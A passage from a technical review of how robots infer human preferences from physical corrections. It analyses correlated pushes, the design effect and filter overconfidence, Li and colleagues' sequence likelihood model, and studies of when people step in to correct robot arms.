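With a learning rate of 0.1, the robot hasn't learned enough to change its plan. It compares the second push with a path on which neither arm moves. Moving only the second arm from that path would squeeze the bag, so the robot takes the repair as a second request for damage. With a rate of 0.4, the robot moves both arms by itself. The person has nothing left to repair, and the robot keeps its mistaken damage weight for the next bag. The damage term cancels only with a rate of 0.6, because the new plan happens to match the path that the first push produced. That plan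 squeezes the bag until the second push arrives.

A robot that never replanned would avoid these problems, but it couldn't use what it had learned until the task was over. Cancellation also leaves the robot's damage weight at −1, when the careful person's is −3. The second push was evidence that the person cared about the bag, but the additive rule only used it to undo the first push's update.

### Five pushes that are worth fewer than two

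Even when each push makes sense by itself, several pushes can repeat the same mistake. Suppose each push gives the robot a reading of one of the owner's weights, with an error of variance σ², and that the errors of any two pushes have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of n errors is nσ² plus n(n − 1)ρσ², the second term coming from the correlations between pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

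σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

If the robot treats n pushes as independent, it calculates the variance of their average as σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single push. When every pair of pushes has correlation ρ, the actual variance is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, so the n pushes contain as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, five pushes with a correlation of 0.5 contain as much information as about 1.7 independent pushes.

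| Pushes | Effective number, ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |

The effective number levels off at 1/ρ as pushes accumulate. For a positive correlation, each error can be split into a shared part with variance ρσ², which is the same in every push, and a fresh part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging shrinks the fresh part toward zero but leaves the shared part unchanged. With a correlation of 0.5, if a robot treated five pushes as independent, its 95 per cent interval would contain the true weight only about 74 per cent of the time. With a hundred pushes, this would fall to 22 per cent.

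Statisticians call the factor 1 + (n − 1)ρ the design effect. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* uses it to work out how many more students a trial needs when it randomises whole seminar groups instead of individuals. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) analysed information sources whose errors follow a joint distribution, focusing on the normal case. They showed that dependent sources are together equivalent to fewer independent ones, and that the upper limits on their precision "tend to be remarkably low".

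A similar correction applies when the robot is choosing between two hypotheses. *Tell Me Why* (2025) derives it for equally correlated Gaussian signals by adding the logarithms of the likelihood ratios and dividing the sum by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. If each of five presses favours a low cup by 2 to 1, counting them separately gives 32 to 1, but with a correlation of 0.5 the correct figure is 3.2 to 1. The nine possibly accidental pushes together brought the evidence for a low cup to more than 10 to 1. If the correction roughly applied to them, the same correlation would reduce their combined evidence to about 1.6 to 1.

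There seem to be no measurements of ρ for pushes on robot arms. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most such correlations in education lie between 0 and 0.2, although the range is very wide. Those figures describe different students in one group, and pushes by one person from one position are probably more alike. Even with a correlation of 0.2, no number of pushes can give more information than five independent ones.

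The correlation must be especially high within a single push. Losey and colleagues' robot updates its weights at every timestep, so if it updated ten times a second, a one-second press would count as ten observations. All ten would come from the same hand movement, and with a correlation of 0.9 they would provide only as much information as 1.1 independent observations.

Wang and Fitzgerald face a similar question when they divide a correction into comparisons. In one version of their method, they align the corrected path with the planned continuation at 30 points and treat each point as a separate preference. Their training objective adds the log-likelihoods of all the comparisons, as if they were independent. But when they score possible goals, they divide the total by the number of comparisons. This gives the whole set the weight of one average comparison, which is correct if the comparisons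 are perfectly correlated and too cautious otherwise. If every goal has the same number of comparisons, the division does not change which goal ranks first, but it does change any probabilities the robot computes from the scores.

### Confident in the wrong weight

A Kalman filter that assumes independent errors will become confident in a wrong value if the errors are shared. Suppose an owner's true table weight is −0.5, but they always lean on the arm, so each push indicates a weight of −1.2. As in the earlier examples, the filter starts at 0 with a variance of 1, H and the observation noise N are both 1, and there is no process noise.

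If the correlation between errors is 0.5, the shared part has a standard deviation of 0.71. A shared error of −0.7 is therefore not unusual, since about one owner in three would have one at least that large in either direction. The table compares the ordinary filter with one that treats the shared error as a second unknown with mean zero and variance 0.5. It leaves out the fresh errors, which would average out.

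| Pushes | Ordinary filter: estimate (standard deviation) | Standard deviations from the truth | Filter with shared error: estimate (standard deviation) | Standard deviations from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.60 (0.71) | 0.1 | −0.60 (0.71) | 0.1 |
| 5 | −1.00 (0.41) | 1.2 | −0.75 (0.61) | 0.4 |
| 20 | −1.14 (0.22) | 2.9 | −0.79 (0.59) | 0.5 |
| 100 | −1.19 (0.10) | 6.9 | −0.80 (0.58) | 0.5 |

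With each push, the ordinary filter's estimate moves further from the true weight and its uncertainty shrinks. After 100 pushes, it gives the true weight almost no probability. The second filter's estimate is also wrong, because these pushes can't be used to separate the owner's preference from the owner's lean. But its standard deviation never falls below 0.58, so the true weight remains plausible.

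Checking the filter's surprises would not reveal the problem. Under the ordinary filter's assumptions, the squared surprises from five pushes, each divided by its expected variance, should add up to about 5. For this owner, the sum would average about 3.3, even with the fresh errors included, so the owner would look steadier than expected. A designer who set N from the scatter of repeated pushes would make matters worse. The scatter shows only the fresh errors, so the designer would choose 0.5 instead of 1, and the filter would become overconfident even sooner.

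Overconfidence also makes the mistake harder to correct. Suppose the owner notices after 20 pushes that the cup is too low and starts pushing it up, with each new push indicating a weight of 0. The ordinary filter would need 27 of these upward pushes to bring its estimate back to −0.5.

Losey and O'Malley's filter learned well from biased simulated users, but those users' corrections shrank to nothing as the robot's plan approached the right one. That bias is less harmful than the bias of an owner who always leans on the arm, which adds the same error even when the plan is already perfect.

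### When is independence a fair approximation?

A designer could judge whether pushes can be read separately by asking whether the person would be content if the robot kept the path produced by any one of them. Someone lowering a coffee cup in two stages probably would be, since each press improves the path by itself. The careful person with the bag would not be content after the first push. When each push is an improvement that the person can make in one movement, a robot that reads pushes separately should rarely learn the wrong thing from an unfinished plan.

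Shared errors matter little when (n − 1)ρ is well below 1. For two pushes with a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation the robot calculates is only about 5 per cent too small. Pushes from different people are less likely to share an error, so one push from each of five people who want the same thing may provide nearly as much information as five independent pushes. This may partly explain why combining twelve people's demonstrations worked so well for Bobu and colleagues.

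Double counting does less harm to a robot that uses only its best estimate. If all the pushes are equally noisy and equally correlated, a simple average is the best way to combine them. With a weak prior, correcting for the correlation therefore changes the robot's confidence much more than its estimate. By contrast, a robot that misreads a half-finished plan gets the estimate wrong.

Counting pushes separately can also make a robot too unsure. An owner who sees that they pushed the cup too low may push slightly too high the next time, so the errors in the two pushes are negatively correlated. If the correlation is −0.5, the two pushes give as much information as four independent ones.

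## How can a robot learn from the whole sequence, and does it help?

A robot that judges each push separately can mistake part of a person's plan for the whole plan. Li and colleagues try to prevent this with a joint likelihood. In their model, the person chooses a sequence of K pushes, and the robot compares that sequence with the others the person could have chosen.

### A score for the whole sequence

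The robot bends its initial plan once for each push, always starting from the path that the previous push produced. This gives K paths, ξ₁ to ξ_K, and the last one contains all the corrections. (The paper prints the initial plan as the path that minimises the robot's estimated reward. This must be a slip, since a robot would maximise a reward.)

Li and colleagues then define a score D, which they call the accumulated evidence:

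D(θ) = Σ δ^(K−i) R(ξ_i; θ) − λ Σ ‖u_i‖², where both sums run over the pushes i = 1 to K.

For three pushes, the first sum is R(ξ₃) + δR(ξ₂) + δ²R(ξ₁). The number δ is a discount that makes earlier paths count for less, and λ sets the cost of effort. (The paper writes α and γ for these two constants.)

The score includes the intermediate paths because people care about what happens on the way. Li and colleagues argue that nobody would crush the groceries just to finish in fewer pushes. The effort term assumes that people don't push without a reason. If some of the pushes would have been pointless for a person with weights θ, then θ is probably wrong.

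As in other noisily rational models, the probability of a sequence rises exponentially with its score:

P(ξ₁, …, ξ_K | θ) = exp D(θ) / ∫ exp D(θ), with the integral over all sequences of K pushes.

This normaliser is even harder to compute than the one for a single push, because it covers every combination of moments and forces. Li and colleagues also use Laplace's method, but they expand around the best possible sequence instead of the robot's current plan. If D*_K(θ) is the highest score that K pushes can reach under θ, then

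P(ξ₁, …, ξ_K | θ) ≈ exp(D(θ) − D*_K(θ)).

A candidate θ gets the maximum value of 1 if the person acted as well as possible under θ, and a lower value the further the person fell short. This limits how much likelihood any candidate can gain, whereas under the single-push approximation the likelihood can grow without limit.

### The two arms scored together

In the two-arm example, scoring the pushes separately favoured the careless person by 7.4 to 1, although the person was careful. The table shows the result of scoring the two pushes together, without a discount. At each step, the person can move one arm or leave both alone.

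| | Careful | Careless |
|---|---|---|
| Reward after moving the first arm | −1 | 2 |
| Reward after then moving the second arm | 2 | 2 |
| Effort of the two pushes | −1 | −1 |
| D for what the person did | 0 | 3 |
| Highest D possible with two corrections | 0 | 3.5 (move the first arm, then stop) |
| Difference | 0 | −0.5 |

The evidence now favours the careful person by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.6 to 1. If the robot started from even odds, it would give the right answer a probability of 62 per cent.

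All of this evidence comes from the second push. A careless person would use 0.5 units of effort to move the second arm and gain nothing. If effort carried no penalty, both differences would be zero and the robot would learn nothing. Separate scoring also counted 0.5 against the careless person for this push, but the 2.5 penalty on the careful person's first push outweighed it. Joint scoring removes that penalty because the benefit of the repaired bag offsets the earlier damage.

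The evidence is weak but favours the correct hypothesis, so repetition helps. If the person moved three bags like this, the odds would grow to 4.5 to 1 in favour of the careful person, whereas scoring the corrections separately would give odds of about 400 to 1 in favour of the careless one. The approximate normaliser overstates the evidence a little; summing over all seven sequences in which nobody moves an arm twice gives 1.3 to 1.

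The result depends on what the person could have done instead. If one correction could move both arms, the careful person's best sequence would score 3, and the robot would favour the careless person by 12 to 1, which is worse than with separate scoring. Participants in Li and colleagues' experiments could correct only one robot at a time, but this limit is not explicit in the published algorithm.

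The result also depends on how much the person cares about damage. For someone who weights damage ten times as heavily as progress, the two pushes score −7 and doing nothing scores 0. The robot would then favour the wrong conclusion, that the person is careless, by about 665 to 1, because D counts the squeezed bag in full. A discount of one eighth or less brings the odds back to 1.6 to 1 for the right answer. So the designer's choice of δ limits how much temporary damage a careful person can cause before the robot takes them for careless.

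### Finding the best sequence in advance

To compute D*_K(θ), the robot has to find the best moments for K pushes, which is a discrete choice, and the best forces, which are continuous. Li and colleagues split the search into these steps:

1. Draw K moments at random, skipping any combination already tried.
2. With those moments fixed, use a gradient-based optimiser to find the forces that give the highest D.
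3. Keep the result if it beats the best score so far.
4. Repeat for a set number of rounds.

A force can be zero, so the search includes sequences with fewer than K real pushes.

Random sampling may miss the best combination because a path with 100 time steps offers about 3.9 million ways to place four pushes. The optimiser can also get stuck on forces that are only locally best. Either failure makes D*_K(θ) too low and the likelihood of that θ too high. For instance, if the search falls 0.5 short of the careless person's best sequence, the evidence from the two arms disappears.

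The search needs only the initial plan, a candidate θ and the constants, so Li and colleagues run it before the task begins and store the results. During the task, the robot bends its path after each push, adds up D for each candidate and subtracts that candidate's stored value. It then applies Bayes' rule and plans a new path. These steps are fast enough to run while a person is pushing.

The stored library is small when there are few candidates. With three candidates and up to four pushes, it holds twelve values. But if each of four weights could take ten values, the designer would have to run 10,000 searches for every K, and a different starting plan would require new searches.

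### Before the last push

Joint scoring does not stop the first push from misleading the robot before the second arrives. With K = 1, the careful person scores −1.5 relative to their best option, which is to do nothing, and the careless person scores 0. The robot so favours the careless person by 4.5 to 1 until the second push reverses the odds.

It can reverse them only by going back to its original prior and scoring both pushes again. If it used its posterior after the first push as the prior for the pair, it would count the first push twice. A robot with this model therefore has to remember every push.

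Another problem is that the normaliser depends on K. With exact sums, a careful person has an 18 per cent probability of moving the first arm if the model allows one correction, and 44 per cent if it allows two. For a careless person, the probabilities are 74 and 85 per cent. A consistent model would give the first push the same probability however many pushes follow, and the robot can't know in advance how many there will be.

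Based on these figures, the robot might also be improved in a way that Li and colleagues do not propose. If it expected a second push and summed over all the possibilities for that push, it would favour the careless person by only 1.9 to 1 after the first push, compared with exact odds of 4.1 to 1 when K = 1.

Replanning between pushes can also deprive the robot of evidence. Suppose the robot starts out 90 per cent sure that the person is careful. After the first push it is still 67 per cent sure, so it moves the second arm itself. That is what the person wants, but it means they don't make the second push, which would have been the only evidence against the careless explanation. The robot therefore ends up less sure that the person is careful than it was at the start.

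Li and colleagues' method includes replanning after each update, but they do not report whether the robots replanned during the experiments. Their formula computes each path by bending the previous one, which matches the real motion only if the robot keeps following the bent path. The stored values of D*_K were also computed on the assumption that the person starts from the initial plan and that only pushes change it. If the robots did replan, the score would include paths that they were no longer following.

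### Two studies with people

Li and colleagues compared three models. The sequence model used D. The independent model calculated a separate likelihood for each push, based on the corrected path's reward and its distance from the robot's plan, and multiplied these likelihoods together. The final-trajectory model compared only the last path with the initial plan, after the task ended.

In the first study, 15 people used the arrow keys in a web browser to steer simulated robots away from a wrong goal. The reward depended on reaching the right goal, avoiding a danger zone, travelling a short distance and, with two robots, staying in formation. Each person completed five episodes. The sequence model identified the reward most accurately overall, both with one robot and with two. The final-trajectory model did about as well with one robot but much worse with two.

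The second study used real pushes. Nine people corrected two Franka Emika Panda arms that were carrying a full grocery bag to the wrong side of a table. They could push or pull either arm, but only one at a time, and they were not supposed to squeeze or stretch the bag. Each person again completed five episodes, and the robot had to pick the right reward from three candidates.

| Model | Accuracy | Episodes out of 45 |
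|---|---|---|
| Whole sequence | 82.22% | 37 |
| Final trajectory only | 53.33% | 24 |
| Each push separately | 31.11% | 14 |

The independent model did no better than guessing, which would be right 33 per cent of the time. In some episodes, it assigned the correct reward a high probability early on, but that probability fell as more corrections arrived. With the sequence model, the correct reward remained the most probable on average.

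Li and colleagues explain the failure in the same way as the two-arm example. They say the first push had to squeeze or stretch the bag slightly, and the independent model treated this as evidence that the bag's shape didn't matter.

### Why the final path was not enough

People could correct one robot's path until it was almost ideal. The finished path then showed what they wanted, and the order of the pushes added little to that.

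With two robots, one part of the finished path might have the right distance from an obstacle and another part the right distance between the robots, but there may be no part with both. Later pushes cannot change motion the robots have already completed, so even the best possible corrections would leave faults in the path. A robot using the final-trajectory model could learn those faults as if they were preferences.

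To illustrate, suppose the right goal in the two-arm example is worth 4 instead of 2, and the bag stays squeezed for the first half of the journey, until the second push, so the final path has a damage of 0.5. For the careful person, the best path moves both arms correctly from the start, and the final path is worth 1.5 less because of the damage. For the careless person, the best path moves only the first arm, and the final path is worth 0.5 less because of the effort of moving the second. The final-trajectory model therefore favours the careless person by 2.7 to 1.

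If pushes can move only one arm at a time, the careful person has no better sequence available. The sequence model therefore favours the careful person by 1.6 to 1. In this example, the model's advantage comes from comparing the person's pushes with what the person could really have done.

### How much do the accuracy figures prove?

The gap between 82 and 31 per cent is too large to dismiss as luck, even though Li and colleagues report no significance tests. The spread they give beside each average appears to be the standard deviation across participants, which is 22 points for the sequence model, 27 for the independent model and 13 for the final-trajectory model. If so, with nine participants, the standard error of each average is below 10 points. But a study of nine people doing one task is weak evidence of how the method would work elsewhere, particularly because the first push in that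 task had to cause damage.

The instructions also suited the model, whose D has two terms, reward and effort. Li and colleagues told participants which features mattered most, showed them a path that followed those priorities, and asked them to correct the robot as well as possible with as little effort as possible. People at home have to work out what they want for themselves, and they may not try to save effort. If someone fidgets with the arm or pushes twice to be sure, the sequence model would still treat every push as having a reason.

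Choosing among three candidates is also much easier than estimating weights. The correct reward was always one of the three, so the study does not test what happens when the robot lacks a feature or when the true weights fall between two candidates.

The paper does not give the values of δ and λ or explain how the researchers chose them. The two-arm example shows how much can depend on λ. If the penalty for moving an arm is 0.5, the evidence favours the careful person by 1.6 to 1. With a penalty of 0.1, this drops to 1.1 to 1, because the needless push hardly matters. With a penalty of 1, the odds are even, because the careful person would also have done better to leave the arms alone. Results for a range of values would have shown whether the 82 per cent accuracy depended on a lucky choice.

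Finally, the comparison may not isolate the effect of dependence. Li and colleagues define the independent likelihood only up to its normaliser and don't say how they computed the normaliser. In the two-arm example, changing the normaliser and the set of options reduced the independent model's error from 7.4:1 to 1.7:1, even though the model still treated the pushes as independent. A fairer test would give both models the same options and an equally accurate normaliser. The independent model would probably still do worse on the grocery task, but perhaps by less.

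Li's doctoral thesis, *Learning to Adapt for Intelligent Robot Behavior* (2023), presents the same two studies and concludes that human corrections are correlated. The studies support this only indirectly, because they measured how well each model identified the reward, not how strongly one push depended on another.

### Slips are different from plans

The sequence model assumes that a person who makes the path worse partway through does so on purpose, to get a better path later. That assumption fits the grocery bag example, but not a case where the person makes the path worse by mistake.

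Suppose the coffee owner makes the clumsy press, lowering the cup but dragging it towards the laptop, and then drags the cup back. The press changes the reward by −0.40 for an owner who wants the cup low and clear of the laptop, and by +0.60 for one who only wants it low. After the second correction, the reward for either owner is 0.84 higher than under the original plan.

The final paths and the effort are worth the same to both owners. If their best possible sequences also score the same, only the intermediate path distinguishes the owners, and it favours the wrong one by e^δ to 1. That ratio is 2.7 to 1 without a discount (δ = 1) and 1.1 to 1 when δ is 0.1. Discounting reduces the harm, but it never makes the repair count as evidence that the drag was a mistake.

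The simple additive rule does better here if the robot keeps the bent path between pushes, because the repair then cancels the drag's effect on the laptop weight. To learn something positive from the repair, a robot would need a model in which part of the first push may have been unintended and people tend to undo unintended changes.

### Treating a shared error as something to learn

The sequence model's discount gives some protection against errors that all the pushes share, such as an owner's constant lean on the arm, although the model was not designed for them. If every push leaves the cup at the same wrong height, the weights on the paths add up to at most 1/(1 − δ), however long the sequence gets. With a δ of 0.5, the robot never counts more than two paths' worth of evidence about the height, which happens to be the limit for pushes with a correlation of 0.5. Without a discount, the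 evidence keeps growing, as it does when the robot counts pushes separately.

A more direct remedy is to add the error to the hidden state, so that the robot estimates both the owner's weight θ and their lean b. The filter with a shared error did this in the earlier example, but each push there depended only on the sum θ + b and fresh noise. A weight of −0.5 with a lean of −0.7 predicts the same pushes as a weight of −1.2 with no lean. As long as the situation stays the same, the robot can only divide the total according to its prior. With prior variances of 1 for the weight and 0.5 for the lean, it assigns two thirds of −1.2 to the weight, so it estimates the weight as −0.8 even after thousands of pushes.

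The robot can separate the weight from the lean if a second scene changes the effect of the weight but not the lean. Suppose it also carries coffee through a scene in which the table count responds only half as strongly to the table weight. The pushes there average 0.5 × (−0.5) − 0.7 = −0.95, instead of −1.2, and the difference of 0.25 comes from the weight alone. The table shows the robot's estimate, with its standard deviation in brackets, when all the pushes come from the first scene and when half come from each. As before, the estimates leave out the fresh errors in the readings, but the standard deviations include them.

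| Pushes in total | One scene | Two scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.79 (0.59) | −0.61 (0.47) |
| 100 | −0.80 (0.58) | −0.54 (0.26) |

The extra scene helps, but slowly, because the robot has to learn from a small difference between two noisy averages. The method also depends on the lean being the same in both scenes. If the owner stood more comfortably in the second scene and leaned by only −0.45, the pushes there would average −0.70. The robot would then gradually become sure that the weight was −1.0, twice its true value.

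A designer could instead measure the lean directly by asking the owner to push the cup to a height that the robot already knows. Any consistent gap between that height and the corrected path would be the owner's error. This takes a few minutes of the owner's time, and it works only if people push towards an assigned height the same way they push towards one they want.

### Giving each push less weight

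If the robot cannot learn the shared error, it can still count the evidence more cautiously. Down-weighting raises the likelihood of each push to a power w between 0 and 1:

P(θ | pushes) ∝ P(θ) × P(u₁ | θ)^w × … × P(u_n | θ)^w.

For n equally correlated pushes with Gaussian errors, the right power for the likelihood is the inverse of the design effect, w = 1/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). With 20 pushes and a correlation of 0.5, w is 0.095, so the pushes count as 1.9 independent pushes. For the leaning owner in one scene, this gives exactly the same result as the filter with a shared error, −0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.59. It is simpler than the filter because the robot needs only a running total of log-likelihoods and a value for ρ.

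The power w has to shrink as pushes accumulate, because a fixed power only delays the robot's overconfidence. For example, one third is the right power for five pushes, but it would make the robot count 100 pushes as 33 when they contain as much information as two.

Unlike estimating the error, down-weighting discounts all the evidence equally, so the robot cannot use a second scene to separate the lean from the preference. It also does not help with an unfinished plan. Halving the log odds in the two-arm example lowers the odds favoring the wrong answer from 7.4:1 to 2.7:1, so the robot still chooses it.

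The averaging that Wang and Fitzgerald use to infer goals is an extreme form of down-weighting, with w equal to one divided by the number of comparisons. They also tested their value functions on people whose corrections they had left out of training, and most versions inferred goals about as well as when the same people appeared in both sets. This hints that the value functions had not picked up strong personal habits, since those should have made performance drop for new people. But the test cannot reveal an error that everyone shares, and it measures the accuracy of the inferred goal, not whether several corrections by one person count as too much evidence.

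A third approach is to make the learning rule tolerate biased pushes without estimating the bias. Mehta's thesis *Robot See, Robot Do* (2025), which includes the StROL method, considers feedback that is noisy or biased because the task is complex or the person has physical limits. Because StROL accepts a wider range of pushes for each likely task, the robot could still learn the right task from a leaning owner's pushes, provided the designer anticipated that task and no other likely task fits the pushes better. If the owner's true preference lay between the anticipated ones, this tolerance could lead the robot to mistake it for one of them.

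### Has anyone built on the sequence model?

No one seems to have independently replicated Li and colleagues' results or directly extended their model to new tasks. Recent research has mostly tried to get more information out of each correction. Wang and Fitzgerald score each correction on its own. Abi Nader and colleagues' method for combining corrections with speech also updates the weights one correction at a time.

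Ngui and colleagues review earlier work on updating one feature at a time and detecting missing features, but not on reasoning over sequences. They address the ambiguity of corrections differently, by letting people move the objects instead of moving the robot. This could reduce the need for linked corrections, because a person who can move the wet patch or the goal does not have to squeeze the bag. It would not help when the fault is in how two arms move together.

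Researchers may have kept the independence assumption because it is convenient. A robot that treats pushes separately can learn continuous weights with a simple update, while the sequence model needs a list of candidates, a search for each one and a record of every push. When each push improves the path by itself, the extra work probably brings little benefit. The grocery study gives a good reason to do it when one push has to make things worse before the next can make them better, but the evidence so far is limited to nine people and one bag.

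## What does the moment of a correction add?

Suppose the robot carries the coffee towards the laptop, and the owner watches for three seconds before pushing the arm aside. The additive update rule uses the push but not the three-second wait, even though an owner who wanted the coffee kept away from the laptop would find it harder and harder to keep still.

The cause is again the Laplace approximation. When nobody pushes, the intended trajectory matches the plan, and the approximation gives it a probability of exp(0) = 1 under every θ. With the exact normaliser, inaction would be evidence that the owner doesn't mind the plan. In Li and colleagues' sequence model, a late push can count against a candidate, but the robot still learns nothing from a run without pushes.

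### Good enough until someone steps in

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, proposed learning from both the times when a person steps in and the times when they don't. The longer version, *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), assumes that people tolerate anything "good enough" and take over as soon as the robot falls below that standard. Let Q(s, a) be a learned score for how bad action a is in situation s, and let B be a threshold. Each run then puts three kinds of constraint on Q:

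- While the person leaves the robot alone, Q(s, a) ≤ B.
- In the last stretch before the person takes over, Q(s, a) > B.
- While the person is in control, their action has a lower Q than any alternative.

Training penalises each constraint violation in proportion to its size. The designer has to decide how long the last stretch before a correction is, since people need time to react and a fault may begin well before anyone notices it. Spencer and colleagues used 15 control steps, or about 3 metres of driving, to match how far ahead their robot planned.

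The robot was a one-tenth-scale model car, and a human supervisor took over its controls when necessary. The comparison method, HG-DAgger, learned only from the takeovers. On a right turn, it needed 223 samples of human control before the car stopped colliding, while Spencer and colleagues' method needed 311. But with HG-DAgger the car ended up weaving, with a steering jerkiness of 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for their method and 0.0114 for the human. So on the real car, learning from the supervisor's inaction mainly made the driving smoother.

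The supervisor had practised stepping in consistently, but most owners have not. In simulation, a supervisor who was too eager to step in wasted effort, while one who was too passive taught the car little. When the simulated supervisor judged similar situations differently, the car's performance levelled off early.

### From a threshold to a probability

People don't all step in at exactly the same point, so Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, replace the sharp threshold with a probability. In their formula, Q is a value, so higher is better:

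P(step in | s, a) = F(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c).

Here a is the action the person would take themselves, and a′ is what they expect the robot to do. The expectation E is taken over their mental model of the robot, because they must decide before seeing its next action. F is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, which turns any number into a probability, and c is the effort of stepping in. The overall probability averages this over the actions a that a noisily rational person might choose.

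Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a worktop. If c is 2 and the person expects to lose 3 units of value with a glass jar and 1 with a plastic one, the probability that they step in is 84 per cent for glass and 16 per cent for plastic.

The same formula can be applied to the coffee. The probability that the first push comes at moment 3 is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)p₃,

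where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of stepping in at each moment. Suppose that the cup nears the laptop over four moments. For an owner who minds, the expected loss from leaving the robot alone is 0, 1, 2 and 3. For one who doesn't mind, it stays at 0. With c at 2 and even odds beforehand, the timing alone gives the following results.

| First push | Probability if the owner minds | Probability if not | Odds that the owner minds |
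|---|---|---|---|
| Moment 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 to 1 |
| Moment 2 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 7 to 1 |
| Moment 3 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 19 to 1 |
| Moment 4 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 16 to 1 |
| None | 0.07 | 0.91 | 1 to 14 |

The robot learns something about the laptop even without using the direction of the owner's push, and it learns nearly as much from a run with no push.

However, multiplying the probabilities for each moment treats each one as an independent decision, which can double count evidence, as with dependent pushes. If the robot applied the formula ten times as often without rescaling it, the odds from an untouched run would grow from 14 to 1 to nearly 300 billion to 1. But the owner may have been looking at their phone, which would explain all the inaction. Allowing a 20 per cent chance that the owner wasn't watching reduces the original odds from 14 to 1 to 3.7 to 1.

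MILE learns a policy rather than reward weights. For a noisily rational person, the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between their log probabilities, so Korkmaz and Bıyık can write the whole formula in terms of the person's policy. They train one neural network for that policy and another for the person's mental model of the robot, using moments with and without intervention.

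In simulation, MILE did best or tied for best on all four tasks, but the simulated people stepped in according to MILE's own formula. In a more informative study, ten people supervised a six-jointed arm fitting a block through a hole. They could take control at any time, and did so during roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the procedure. MILE predicted their interventions better than a plain neural network trained on the earlier rounds or always predicting that nobody would step in.

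The model uses only the current situation. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people also look at how the motion develops, for instance when they let a robot fail in a recoverable way before taking over. Korkmaz and Bıyık also assume that people accurately predict what the robot will do.

### People are stricter with a competent robot

Both methods treat the point at which a person steps in as a fixed property of the person or the task. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* that it also depends on how well the robot has been doing. Sixty people each supervised a seven-jointed robot arm through 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and could push the arm whenever they liked. The robot was on course to succeed in 75 per cent of attempts for half of the people and 25 per cent for the other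 half.

People corrected the competent robot sooner than the incompetent one, although Wang and colleagues had expected them to trust the competent robot and correct it later. When the robot took short, efficient paths, people first corrected the competent one after 13.5 seconds on average and the incompetent one after 14.3. When it exaggerated its motion to make its goal obvious, the times were 13.6 and 14.8 seconds. There was no such difference when the robot disguised its goal. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

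People also made different mistakes with the two robots. The first two rows of the table are reported averages, and the other rows are derived from them.

| | Robot on course to succeed in 25% of attempts | In 75% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected needlessly | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Evidence for success when nobody steps in | 8.7 to 1 | 32 to 1 |
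| Evidence for failure when somebody does | 44 to 1 | 9.9 to 1 |
| Share of untouched attempts that were failures | 26% | 1% |

By these figures, the lack of a correction is good evidence that an attempt succeeded if the robot is competent, but much weaker evidence if it is incompetent. Wang and colleagues conclude the reverse, because they report that 7.1 per cent of untouched attempts were failures with the competent robot and 4.1 per cent with the incompetent one. Those percentages do not fit the error rates in the first two rows. The error rates are probably more reliable, because they imply about 1,900 corrections, close to the 1,950 collected in the study.

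Either way, these people had little to do except watch, and they believed that a bonus depended on the robot's success. An owner at home may be cooking or on the phone, so their inaction is probably weaker evidence.

The timing results also call for some caution because the analysis treated all 1,950 corrections as independent, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation. Each person gave about 32 corrections on average. If the corrections from one person had a correlation of only 0.1 with each other, those 32 would contain as much information as about 8 independent ones. The error rates in the table do not have this problem, because the researchers calculated them for each person first.

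MILE does not easily explain this finding. Someone who expects the robot to act well should expect a smaller gap between its next action and the one they would choose, so the formula predicts that they will step in less readily. To fit the results, c would have to fall as the robot becomes more competent. If the coffee owner's c fell from 2 to 1 but the robot still assumed 2, then after a first push at moment 2 the robot would infer odds of 7 to 1 that the owner minds the laptop, when the correct odds would be 3.2 to 1.

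### What prompts people to step in?

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* examined this question with a larger data set from the same group, covering 120 participants, 7,435 attempts and 3,585 corrections. It attributes all of this data to the 2025 study, but that study reports 60 participants and 3,840 attempts. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them, but it followed preset paths. Everyone received the full bonus and an explanation afterwards.

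The researchers described each moment of the robot's motion by seven features, including how closely the robot followed a smooth path to the correct hole, how directly it was heading there, how steady its velocity was, how clearly its motion revealed the goal, and how efficient the path was. A transformer, a type of neural network suited to sequences, used these features to estimate the probability that a person would have stepped in by each moment. For comparison, the researchers gave another transformer only the efficiency feature, which reflects the usual assumption that people respond to how far the motion is from optimal.

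The model with seven features was better at identifying the moments after a correction had begun, and it predicted the number of corrected attempts more accurately. Its timing errors were also smaller, except when the data included only corrections in the first 70 per cent of the motion. No single feature was decisive. Removing efficiency made the predictions worse once later corrections were included, so optimality matters, but people also respond to other things. Removing the distance to the hole improved the predictions in most of the tests.

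The researchers conclude that people's decisions depend on the history of the motion. That is plausible, but this comparison does not establish it, because both transformers received the whole sequence. It shows the value of extra features, not of memory. Both transformers also received the rest of the planned path, which the people who intervened never saw.

### When does timing help to identify the goal?

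The same study then tested whether the moment of a correction helps a robot work out where the person wants the shape to go. The robot scores each possible goal by combining two sources:

P(goal | moment, grasp) ∝ P(moment | goal, plan)^0.8 × P(grasp | goal)^0.2.

The first factor comes from the timing model. The second comes from where the person grasps the gripper and which way they first move it. A small network uses these to predict where the person will let go, and the robot compares that point with each possible goal.

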